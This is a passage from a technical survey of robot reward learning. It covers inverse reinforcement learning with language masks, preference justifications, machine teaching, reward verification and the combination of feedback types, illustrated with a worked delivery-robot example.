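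For the real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. On new preferences, without fine-tuning, Masked IRL had 45% less regret than the baseline when it used the language model's masks and 59% less when it used perfect ones. Each model only had to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories, so this test couldn't reveal loopholes in the learned reward that a robot might find when planning its own movements.

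### Using demonstrations to clarify a vague instruction

If the user says only "Stay away", the demonstration may show what to stay away from. A second language model (GPT-5) receives the vague instruction, the demonstrated trajectory and the shortest path between the same two points. It writes a fuller instruction that would explain why the demonstration departs from the shortest path. If the arm swings wide of the laptop, the fuller instruction should be "Stay away from the laptop".

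The tests used six simple preferences, each about one object. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). On average, 76.4% of the clarifications were correct. The table shows how the type of instruction affected the masks.

| Instruction | Share of kept numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
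| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but didn't reduce the loss of relevant ones. Losing a relevant number is the worse error, because the learned reward then ignores something the user cares about. A vague instruction probably leads the model to keep several possible objects, whereas a wrong clarification names only the wrong object, so the model drops the right one.

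On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the baseline with vague ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the experiments ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round. A user couldn't choose that round without already having the correct instructions.

A clarified instruction also depends on the demonstration. If the arm happened to pass far from the table while avoiding the laptop, the language model might write "Stay away from the table". The mask would then cover the laptop, and the learner would treat a coincidence in the demonstration as the user's stated wish.

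### Justifying a preference

A person can use a justification to tell the learner how serious the reason for a preference was. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) test this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, using a racing game in which a car should cover as much track as possible without driving on the grass. They train a world model, a learned simulator, on recordings of earlier drives. A person drives inside this simulator for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and then compares pairs of short clips from these drives.

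For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it is automatically preferred, and if both are, the person picks the better one. The answer becomes a label μ, the target probability that the first clip is better. When the first clip is preferred, μ is 1 if the second was unsafe and 0.75 if both were safe but the first showed better driving, whereas a preference without the safety judgments would always give μ = 1.

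The reward model then minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss,

−μ · log P(first ≻ second) − (1 − μ) · log P(second ≻ first)

This loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals μ, which requires a difference in reward of log(μ / (1 − μ)). For μ = 0.75, the target is 1.1 points. For μ = 1, the target has no upper limit, so training keeps widening the difference in reward between the safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that such a reward puts safety first, but the proof only shows that safety answers have more influence on the model while its predictions are uncertain, which doesn't guarantee safe driving.

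Each method learned from 500 comparisons, and the car it trained then drove ten times. With justifications, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with bare preferences. It slowed down for bends, and it scored significantly lower than the best car trained on bare preferences. Answering with justifications took 7.9 seconds per comparison, only about half a second longer than without them.

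The method depends on correct answers about pairs that include an unsafe clip. The car began to fail when more than about 15% of these answers were wrong, but it still stayed almost entirely off the grass when Kazantzidis and colleagues reversed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on 2% of the answers involving an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, not counting clips that either of them skipped as unclear.

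These justifications are choices from a menu, and the reward model receives only the number μ, not the word "grass". It still has to learn from the images what was wrong with a clip. The car drove well when either the grass or the road changed colour, but much worse when both did. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the model had learned to stay on grey and avoid green.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, with a separate weight for each danger. Lowering the weight on collisions from 1 to 0.98 limits the target difference to 3.9 points. Collisions became more common, as expected, but so did driving into potholes, because a collision often pushed the car into one. Whoever sets these weights therefore has to consider how one accident leads to another.

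### Reasons in free text

To tell the learner which feature decided a preference, the reason itself has to enter the reward model. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, do this with sentences such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a vector, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into another. The method splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder, which splits the reward into r∥ and r⊥. For a comparison between trajectories A and B, the main terms of the loss are

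Bradley–Terry loss using only r∥ + λ · (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

The first term makes the stated reason explain the preference, and the second discourages the remainder from explaining it.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward was higher for the correct trajectory.

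| Training method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences only | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 62% | 80% |
| Reasons with the split reward | 82% | 94% |

When only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons, accuracy on picking was still 78%. The network doesn't initially link the word "larger" to size. If the larger cube had been red in both tasks, the network could have satisfied the loss by linking "larger" to redness instead. The shared reason helps because it connects two tasks in which the colours differ. A program supplied all the reasons, so they were always true, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be less reliable.

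### Letting language write the features

A mask can only choose among existing features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, in which a language model also writes new ones. The user watches the robot and types a correction, and the language model then makes up to three kinds of edit:

1. It adds a missing feature, writing the code that computes it.
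2. It generalises a feature that is too narrow, for example from "distance to the laptop" to "distance to electronics".
3. It removes features that don't matter.

Maximum-entropy IRL then fits the weights of the edited features to demonstrations. (*GRACE* (2025) goes further and has a language model write the whole reward as a program, based on the demonstrations.)

In seven grid-world scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. When the same language model rewrote the whole feature list from a single prompt, the scores were between 0.64 and 0.99. In separate trials, the three kinds of edit went wrong 8.6%, 5.7% and 3.8% of the time. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one error.

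Users may also fail to notice that a correction is needed. In one test sequence, the robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, which has a phone next to it. The robot's reward contains nothing about phones, but the robot avoids both objects and the user approves. When someone takes the laptop away, the robot carries the coffee over the phone. The user was right to approve the earlier behaviour, but that approval did not show that the reward lacked a feature for phones.

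FLEX sets the weights from the demonstrations alone, so it ignores the word "further" in "stay even further away from the laptop". According to the paper, the language model handles widely shared preferences well but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. For example, someone who wants coffee kept away from a borrowed laptop but doesn't mind it near their own old phone would get a rule about all electronics.

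### What the instruction leaves unsaid

People rarely mention what they consider obvious. The owner of the delivery robot might say "Take the parcel to the door" and demonstrate the dry route. A language model that marks only the features relevant to that sentence would mask out mud, and the loss would push b towards zero. The robot would be indifferent between the dry and muddy routes, although the demonstration alone would have taught it to avoid mud. The simulated tests of Masked IRL hardly cover this case, because their instructions were based on the features in the true reward.

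A feature's importance can also change with the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a stove, which a robot arm can ignore when cold but should avoid when hot. A fixed decision to keep or drop "distance to the stove" is wrong in one of the two cases, although a mask that keeps both the distance and the temperature would let a neural-network reward combine them. The paper's solution uses no language. People compare pairs of states and say in which one the robot better respects a single feature, and the learner uses these comparisons to learn how the feature's importance depends on the rest of the state.

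The robot could also ask about what the demonstrations leave unclear. If a demonstrator moves a cup past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care how close it gets, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It names such a feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

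Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The new demonstrations improved the learned reward when the robot had named the feature, but made it slightly worse when the robot had given no guidance or had only shown its current behaviour. This difference arose mostly because the learner gave the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. People also became less careful about the features the robot hadn't named, so the learner still needed the original demonstrations for those.

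The study gave the robot the correct feature to name. In the simulated version with eight features, a language model first removes those that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, with instructions to discard any whose importance is unclear. This filter spares people pointless questions about forks and apples, but it can stop the robot from asking about something that matters only to a particular user.

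## How much side information is enough?

A robot that can ask questions also needs to know when to stop asking, which depends on what it will use the reward for. One demonstration of the dry route is enough for a delivery robot that will only work in the first room, but not for one that may also work in the muddy room.

### Measuring the loss that remains

Lazzati and Metelli measure how far a set of feedback falls short of a particular use. Write R for the feasible set and L(r, x) for the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward. If the use is planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret in the environment where the robot will work. The uninformativeness of the feedback is then

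I = min over x of max over r in R of L(r, x)

The robust choice is the one that achieves this minimum. It follows the same minimax rule as PAGAR but allows any loss, not just regret. If I is zero, there is a choice that works whatever the true reward is.

For imitation, the loss is the difference between the robot's return and the demonstrator's. A robot that knows the demonstrator's policy can copy it and get the same return under every reward, so I is zero even if the feasible set is large. Planning in a new environment is harder. After the dry-route demonstration, the robust choice in the muddy room is again to deliver half the time, which gives an I of 0.5 if we scale every reward (a, b) to length one.

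Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli compare this with a robust approach on a simulated three-lane road, where a person called Alice assigns unknown values to three kinds of object. The task is to estimate how much more return she gets from always steering right than from always steering left. After six pieces of feedback (demonstrations and comparisons), the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The true difference is 0.39, but the feedback doesn't establish that it is positive.

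The robust choice can be an action that isn't the best under any candidate reward. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0 and 0.5 points under one candidate, and 0, 1 and 0.5 under the other. The third action is the robust choice because it loses only half a point under either candidate, while choosing the best action for the wrong candidate loses a whole point.

The measure also distinguishes harmless disagreements from serious ones. Suppose one candidate gives two actions 1 and 0 points, and the other gives them 0.9 and 1. The candidates favour different actions, so the feedback fails the test of Skalse and colleagues, which requires them to give the same result. But a robot that always takes the first action loses at most 0.1. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the two actions equally would be better still, but this would lose half a point under the first candidate. The best mixture takes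 the first action 91% of the time.)

### Counting the delivery robot's answers

The table tracks the delivery robot example as one demonstration and two preferences are added. It shows the range of directions, in degrees, still possible for the pair (a, b), and the uninformativeness for rooms where every delivery crosses one, two or three muddy cells.

| Feedback | New inequality | Directions left | One cell | Two cells | Three cells |
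| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration of the dry route | a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Owner prefers delivering through one muddy cell to staying put | a + b ≥ 0 | 45° | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Owner prefers staying put to delivering through three muddy cells | a + 3b ≤ 0 | 26.6° | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

The remaining directions run from b = −a/3 to b = −a and include the true reward, b = −a/2. The robot can now infer that it should deliver through one muddy cell and stay put when there are three or more. The choice is still undecided when there are two, but the robot loses nothing either way, because under the true reward delivering through two muddy cells is worth exactly as much as staying put. It cannot infer this from the remaining directions.

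The two answers are thus enough for any room with a single delivery, but not if the robot can carry three parcels at once across five muddy cells. That trip is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 points to the owner but −2 under b = −1, a value that is still feasible.

Side information matters when it bears on something the demonstrations left open. In Wen and colleagues' grid, changing the weight on the formula changed the robot's success but hardly affected the fit to the demonstrations.

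A small feasible set can still exclude the true reward. Suppose the owner labels the three-cell delivery a success, and the learner assumes that every delivery outranks every failure. This requires a + 3b ≥ 0, which leaves a feasible set of only 18.4 degrees and excludes the true reward. The calculated uninformativeness for the three-cell room falls to zero because every remaining reward favours delivering, but under the true reward the robot loses half a point per trip. Lazzati and Metelli describe the general trade-off, in which a stricter reading of the feedback reduces the error the learner can calculate but risks a larger error that it can't calculate.

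If the owner also says they prefer staying put to the three-cell delivery, the only direction left is b = −a/3. The learner then appears to have identified the reward exactly, but that reward is wrong.

### Emergency stops and corrections

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian et al.) compares demonstrations and preferences with two other kinds of feedback, treating each as a comparison between two trajectories.

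- With an emergency stop, a person halts the robot partway through a run. The learner infers that remaining in that place for the rest of the run would be better than finishing it.
- With a correction, a person replaces the robot's trajectory with a better one from the same starting point.

If the owner stops the delivery robot just before three muddy cells, the learner infers a + 3b ≤ 0, just as it would from a preference. If the owner redirects the robot from the muddy route to the dry one, the learner infers b ≤ 0.

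Stopping the robot too late can mislead the learner. Suppose the reward is a for a delivery and b for each step spent in mud, and a five-step trip has one dry step, three muddy steps and then the delivery. If the owner reacts late and stops the robot at its first muddy step, it stays there and spends four steps in mud. The learner compares this with three steps in mud plus a delivery and infers 4b ≥ a + 3b, which means a step in mud is worth at least as much as a delivery.

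### Which feedback cuts the feasible set most

Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the feasible set, counting only weight vectors with length at most one. With two weights, this is the area of a slice of a disc. In the delivery example, the slice shrinks from 25% of the disc after the demonstration to 12.5% after the first preference and 7.4% after the second.

One experiment compared the four kinds of feedback on a small grid with two features. With five randomly chosen queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, the order was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

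Demonstrations are informative at first because each contains many choices. With four possible actions, each step implies that the chosen action is at least as good as the other three, so a five-step demonstration can provide 15 inequalities, while a comparison provides one. Counting each as one query favours demonstrations because it ignores the extra effort they usually take.

With unlimited data, comparisons do better than demonstrations because they can also rank imperfect behaviours. In the delivery robot's first room, they halve the 90 degrees of uncertainty that unlimited perfect demonstrations leave. In a sweep from one to 20 queries, comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 or more but didn't overtake them, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries they would need to do so.

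This result also depends on the demonstrator being perfect, since one whose mistakes follow a known model can reveal both weights exactly.

### When comparisons add nothing

Larian and colleagues state that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible set than any of the other three kinds of feedback. The simple half of the proof is that each of the other kinds amounts to a restricted set of comparisons, so allowing all comparisons can't leave more rewards feasible.

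The word "strictly" depends on a further assumption in the paper's appendix that at least one true comparison excludes a positive volume of the rewards the other feedback allows.

This fails if deliveries are the only feature. A demonstration of a delivery and every informative comparison both imply a ≥ 0, so the two feasible sets are the same. It can also fail with two features. If the first room offered only the dry and muddy routes, demonstrations and comparisons would both give only b ≤ 0.

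Corrections need a different condition, because they can only compare trajectories from the same starting point. If every trajectory has the same starting point, unlimited corrections are as informative as unlimited comparisons.

### What one environment cannot reveal

Sometimes no amount of feedback in an environment is enough. Suppose a room has no mud, so the robot can only deliver or stay put. Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops in that room can show that deliveries are good, but they can't reveal anything about b.

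Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider the difference in feature counts between every pair of trajectories in an environment. If a second environment produces a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can reproduce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

The proof constructs such a reward by changing the true one in a direction that has no effect in the first environment. In the delivery example, that direction is the mud weight, b. Lowering b from −0.5 by any amount changes nothing in the dry room, but lowering it by more than 0.5 makes delivering in the muddy room worse than staying put.

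*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) contains an earlier form of the result. If every available behaviour has the same total for some combination of features, the learner may never find out how much that combination is worth, even if the learner can add known bonuses to the reward and watch how the demonstrator responds.

The theorem covers only environments that provide no information about some direction. It doesn't apply to the delivery robot's first room, where the options differ in both deliveries and mud. Even unlimited comparisons in that room leave 45 degrees of uncertainty, because no choice there shows whether three muddy cells outweigh a delivery. An environment can therefore leave the reward ambiguous even when it involves every feature.

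To see how common this is, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid with two features and computed the feasible set from all optimal demonstrations in each. The fraction of possible rewards that remained feasible was small in some layouts and much larger in others.

### Choosing the most informative feedback

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the correct answer could teach it with as few examples as possible. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) apply this to rewards with a four-step method.

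1. Compute the best policy under the true reward and list the inequalities this policy implies.
2. Remove the inequalities that follow from the others.
3. Generate possible demonstrations from every starting point.
4. Repeatedly choose the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities, until none are missing.

On 20 random grids with eight features, the method chose about 17 single-step demonstrations on average. A learner trained on them took a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An older method, which chose demonstrations that reduced the volume of the feasible set, stopped after five to eight, and the resulting policies were wrong in 19% to 31% of states.

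The older method can stop too early because a set with zero volume can still contain very different rewards. The delivery robot's owner is indifferent between staying put and delivering through two muddy cells. If a demonstrator does each once, the learner infers a + 2b = 0, a line that has no area and gives the right ratio between the two weights. If the reward also had a weight for noise, the feasible set would be a flat surface with no volume, but the noise weight could still be positive or negative.

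Brown and Niekum state that their method comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best solution. For this kind of step-by-step selection, the factor applies to the number of inequalities covered, compared with the best set of demonstrations of the same size. The method may need more than the minimum number of demonstrations to cover all the inequalities.

Larian and colleagues extend the idea to all four kinds of feedback and to several environments, because some important feedback may be impossible to give in a single environment. They first list every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could provide. Their method, HSCOT (Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching), then repeatedly selects the environment that can provide the most inequalities not yet covered. Once the selected environments cover the full list, a second stage selects individual pieces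 of feedback within them in the same way.

### What the tests of HSCOT found

The experiments used two kinds of grid world. In one, each layout had randomly generated features. In the other, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the true reward had weights of −1 for distance from the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step. For each kind, Larian and colleagues generated 50 layouts and kept 10 out of the teaching. They repeated the procedure ten times and compared HSCOT with a teacher that picked the same number of queries at random.

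HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out layouts of the first kind with every type of feedback, and close to zero on the lava grids. Random selection had more regret on both. Emergency stops gave the weakest result, with an average regret of 0.188 in a map of all 50 lava layouts, compared with zero for the other three types of feedback.

HSCOT used about four layouts of the first kind to teach with demonstrations. It needed 12 lava layouts to teach with emergency stops, because each stop compares only two ways of continuing the same trajectory.

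HSCOT also covered every inequality on the list, while random selection covered only a small fraction. But regret on the held-out layouts is better evidence than coverage. HSCOT continues until it covers the whole list, so full coverage is expected, and coverage doesn't measure ambiguity directly because the list can include inequalities that follow from others.

With random selection, emergency stops outperformed comparisons on the lava grids, although the theory ranks comparisons first when feedback is unlimited. The stops tended to occur just before the robot entered lava, the most important part of the reward. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons provided no information about it. A well-timed stop can therefore teach a robot more than many irrelevant comparisons.

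### Does the teacher have to know the answer?

HSCOT requires a teacher who knows the true reward and how every training environment works. On the lava grids, such a teacher could give the learner the four weights directly. The experiments are useful as a benchmark because they show how little feedback could be enough, but they don't show that a person could choose that feedback. They also compare HSCOT only with random query selection, so it is unclear how much HSCOT gains over a learner that picks its own questions.

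The method treats every answer as correct, so a single mistake can exclude the true reward, which is a serious problem with noisy teachers. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the teacher and learner share. If the inequalities all come from deliveries and mud, the robot can satisfy all of them and still disturb a sleeping child.

The held-out layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts. The test therefore shows that the reward transferred to new arrangements of familiar objects, but it did not cover places with a new kind of hazard.

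### How many answers are enough?

A simple formula suggests that a few random comparisons go a long way. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) calculate that removing x% of the ambiguity takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random comparisons. Seven would remove 99%. The calculation assumes that each comparison eliminates half of the wrong rewards that remain.

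Random comparisons do not keep halving the feasible set of rewards, because they are less likely to eliminate a reward that is close to the true one. With two weights and comparisons in uniformly random directions, the average share of rewards left after k answers is 1/(k + 1). Seven answers leave 12.5% on average, and reaching 1% takes 99. To halve the feasible set each time, the learner has to choose its comparisons.

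When there are many weights, a large cut in volume can also leave each weight nearly as uncertain as before. With 100 weights, narrowing the range of each by 5% removes 99.4% of the volume.

Amin and colleagues prove stronger bounds for a person whose unknown reward stays the same across a series of tasks, each of which adds a known bonus. If the learner can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs to estimate every state's reward to within ε grows only as log(1/ε). The learner does this by binary search. In each state, the demonstrator can stay or move to a reference state worth zero, and the learner sets the bonus for staying so that this choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the middle of its remaining range. Each demonstration halves the range, so ten narrow it by a factor of 1,024.

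The number doesn't depend on how many states there are, because each demonstration in this proof shows the person's choice in every state. A recording of a single trip would show much less.

Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues then count mistakes, meaning tasks where the robot loses more than ε compared with the best policy. The person gives a demonstration only after a mistake. The learner encloses the possible rewards in an ellipsoid and acts on the reward at its centre, and each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown weights, the number of mistakes is at most

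2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

where the logarithm is natural and the features are scaled to a standard size. For ε = 0.1, this gives 48 mistakes with two weights and 1,064 with ten. No method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε) in the worst case. If the person provides single trajectories instead of whole policies, the upper bound grows by a further factor of roughly 1/ε².

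This approach doesn't require the learner to identify the reward. The bound doesn't restrict when mistakes happen, so a robot that has worked perfectly for years can still make one the first time it enters a muddy room.

### Testing a reward before using it

Checking whether a robot has a suitable reward can take fewer questions than teaching it one. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) design tests for this. They assume that the robot acts optimally under its own reward and that this reward uses the same features as the tester's.

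For example, in a grid with a reward of 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water, two questions are enough to verify any such robot. The first checks that the robot prefers going to the goal over crossing more ordinary cells, and the second checks that it prefers crossing ordinary cells over crossing water.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments can be enough to check a robot for every environment with the same states and true reward, even if the actions and their effects differ. The tester must know the true reward, be able to build any environment, and see everything the robot would do in both. The number of tests then stays constant, while the number of queries needed to learn the reward grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision.

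If the tester can only watch which action the robot takes in selected states, a pass proves less, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

The tester may also be unable to write down the true reward, so Brown and colleagues built tests from answers to preference questions in a simulated driving task. When a program gave the answers, one test classified every reward correctly using only six of the 100 questions. In a small pilot with human answers, accuracy was 72%.

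## What happens when the signals are mixed or disagree?

A person can be reliable with one kind of feedback and unreliable with another. Someone who steers a robot arm badly may still be able to tell which of two deliveries went better. A learner that combines signals has to weight each one by its likely reliability, and this weighting affects both its choice of questions and the reward it infers.

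### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the order in which a robot should ask for demonstrations and comparisons. They used eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for asking questions and four for testing the result. The reward depended on the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, so the learner had three weights to find. After each answer, the learner ruled out every reward that the answer contradicted, then chose the next question to leave the smallest set of possible rewards. It asked ten questions, and the experiment covered 50 different true rewards.

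Demonstrations shrank the feasible set of reward functions quickly at first and then stopped helping, while comparisons shrank it more slowly but eventually by more. When the learner could choose between them, it did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later, the order Ibarz et al. and Palan et al. had already chosen by hand.

The selection rule somewhat favoured demonstrations. It scored a demonstration by the average size of the set it would leave, but a comparison by the larger of the two sets its answers could leave, and an average can't exceed the worst case. The answers also contained no errors.

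### When people make mistakes

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that people answer perfectly in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people with different rationality coefficients β and calculated how much the robot would learn from the best available question of each type. When β was the same for every type, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β.

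Suppose the owner of the delivery robot wants parcels left at one of four doors, but the robot doesn't know which. A demonstrator could also stop at any of 96 other places. Stopping at the right door earns 1 point, and stopping anywhere else earns 0. The table shows the expected information from one demonstration and from one comparison between two of the doors.

| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
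| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 0.5 bits |

A careful demonstrator identifies the right door by going straight to it, while a careless one usually stops at one of the 96 irrelevant places, which the comparison leaves out.

However, the crossover depends on the task. If the robot is deciding between b = −0.5 and b = −3 in its first room, a demonstration provides 0.11 bits at β = 1 and none if the demonstrator is perfect, because a perfect demonstrator takes the dry route under both rewards. Asking a judge to compare a muddy delivery with staying put provides 0.21 bits at β = 1, as before, and a full bit if the judge is perfect.

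### Trusting a person too much or too little

A wrong β also changes what the learner infers from an answer. Suppose the owner presses the wrong button and appears to prefer staying put to a muddy delivery. A learner that assumes β = 1 multiplies its odds in favour of b = −3 by 2.3, while one that assumes β = 5 multiplies them by 13, because such a mistake is very unlikely under β = 5.

Ghosal and colleagues measured this effect on coloured grids. Their learner first estimated β by asking the simulated person for feedback on four known rewards, five times each. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the person was much noisier than β = 1 implies, this learner had significantly less regret than one that always assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one given the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

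They then simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped when the person was short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment of a trajectory, although a model of the actual bias often did much better. Estimating β didn't help when the person was over-optimistic about uncertain outcomes. A lower β accounts for more random mistakes, but an optimist's mistakes are all in the same direction.

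Seven people tried the method on a similar grid, where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped especially when the robot could choose which type of feedback to ask for, because a robot that assumes β = 1 for every type may keep asking for demonstrations that the person can't give well.

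### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared a wider range of signals. Their ten simulated tasks were six with walking, running or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. Programs generated six kinds of feedback:

- a rating of a clip from 1 to 10;
- a comparison of two clips;
- a demonstration by an expert policy;
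- a correction of a clip by the expert policy;
- a description, which gives the average reward of a group of similar states and actions;
- a descriptive preference, which says which of two such groups has the higher reward.

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained new agents on the frozen models. Each task had five datasets, each with 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups.

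On three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. On others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations did best on Swimmer. But 10,000 descriptions amount to a table of the true reward, averaged over small regions. A person who could supply that table would have little need for reward learning, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect.

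A reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well agents trained on it performed. On Ant, the correlation was high but the agents did badly. On Humanoid, the agents came close to the experts although the correlation was lower than on the other body tasks.

The experiments also added noise to the feedback. For ratings, comparisons and descriptions, the noise went into the underlying rewards, so clips of similar quality were more likely to swap ranks than very different ones. For demonstrations, it went into the recorded states and actions. Descriptions were the most robust, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Models trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that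 it stopped the models from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips.

### Averaging reward models

Metz and colleagues combined the six reward models by averaging their predictions, and also tried giving less weight to models whose predictions were less certain. The combination matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d it performed no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

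In a preliminary test on HalfCheetah with four training runs, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections scored higher than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type, and a mixture of four types that included them did relatively poorly.

Averaging the models can fail even when one of them is exactly right. If the correct model has b = −0.5 and another has b = −3, their average is −1.75, and the robot does not deliver in the muddy room. Weighting the models by certainty helps only if the wrong model is less certain.

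*MAVRL* fits one reward to all the feedback at once, with a separate likelihood for each type. Its experiments used simulated preferences, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. On a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, the joint method scored at least 93 in three grid worlds and a lunar-landing task. Averaging separately trained models instead scored between 47 and 94.

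Combining feedback types helps partly because it provides more feedback. Another experiment therefore fixed the total at 64 pieces for the grids and 256 for the lander, to find the best split between types.

| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 (preferences) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
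| Grid with a trap | 74.5 (preferences) | 75.5 (preferences and ratings) | 46.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

A well-chosen pair of signal types did better than any single type on two of the grids, but splitting the same budget among four types often wasted it. Similarly, no mixture was best on every task in LEOPARD's tests.

### Contradictions between hard constraints

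Suppose the owner prefers a muddy delivery to staying put. With a = 1, this means b is at least −1. The owner then presses the wrong button and appears to prefer staying put to carrying two parcels across one muddy cell, which requires 2 + b ≤ 0, so b is at most −2. No value of b satisfies both. If a can vary as well, the only reward function that fits the demonstration and both answers assigns zero to everything.

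An empty feasible set is useless for planning, but it does show that something is wrong. Multiplying likelihoods instead always leaves some reward with the highest score, so a conflict between the signals can go unnoticed.

### One preference against twenty demonstrations

Suppose the learner initially considers b = −0.5 and b = −3 equally likely. It then receives 20 demonstrations of the dry route and one preference for a muddy delivery over staying put. The table shows the resulting odds between the two values of b under three assumed values of the demonstrator's β, with β = 1 for the preference throughout.

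| Assumed β for demonstrations | After 20 dry trips | After adding the preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 754 to 1 for b = −3 | 144 to 1 for b = −3 |
| 5 | 4.8 to 1 for b = −3 | 1.1 to 1 for b = −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 for b = −3 | 4.6 to 1 for b = −0.5 |

At β = 1, each dry trip multiplies the odds for the wrong reward by 1.39, while the preference multiplies the odds for the true one by 5.2. Five trips are enough to cancel the preference, and with 20 the learner is more than 99% sure of the wrong answer. Trusting the preference more can reverse this result without changing the data. If we raise β to 5 for the preference and keep β = 1 for the demonstrations, that one answer outweighs all 20 trips by 27 to 1. The learner would give the answer just as much weight if the owner had pressed the wrong button.

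The error in the first row comes from setting β too low. Someone who takes the dry route 20 times out of 20 is a very reliable demonstrator, and a learner that assumes otherwise can explain the consistency only by exaggerating the penalty for mud. Assuming too little reliability is therefore not always safe. Ghosal and colleagues claim to prove that, whatever β the learner assumes, no reward makes an optimal person's choices more likely than the true reward does. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the first room is a counterexample because b = −3 makes the dry route more probable than the true reward does.

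The odds only compare the two candidates with each other, so they don't reveal the problem. Even with b = −3, a demonstrator with β = 1 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of taking the dry route 20 times in a row. Checking this absolute probability would have shown that neither candidate fits at β = 1.

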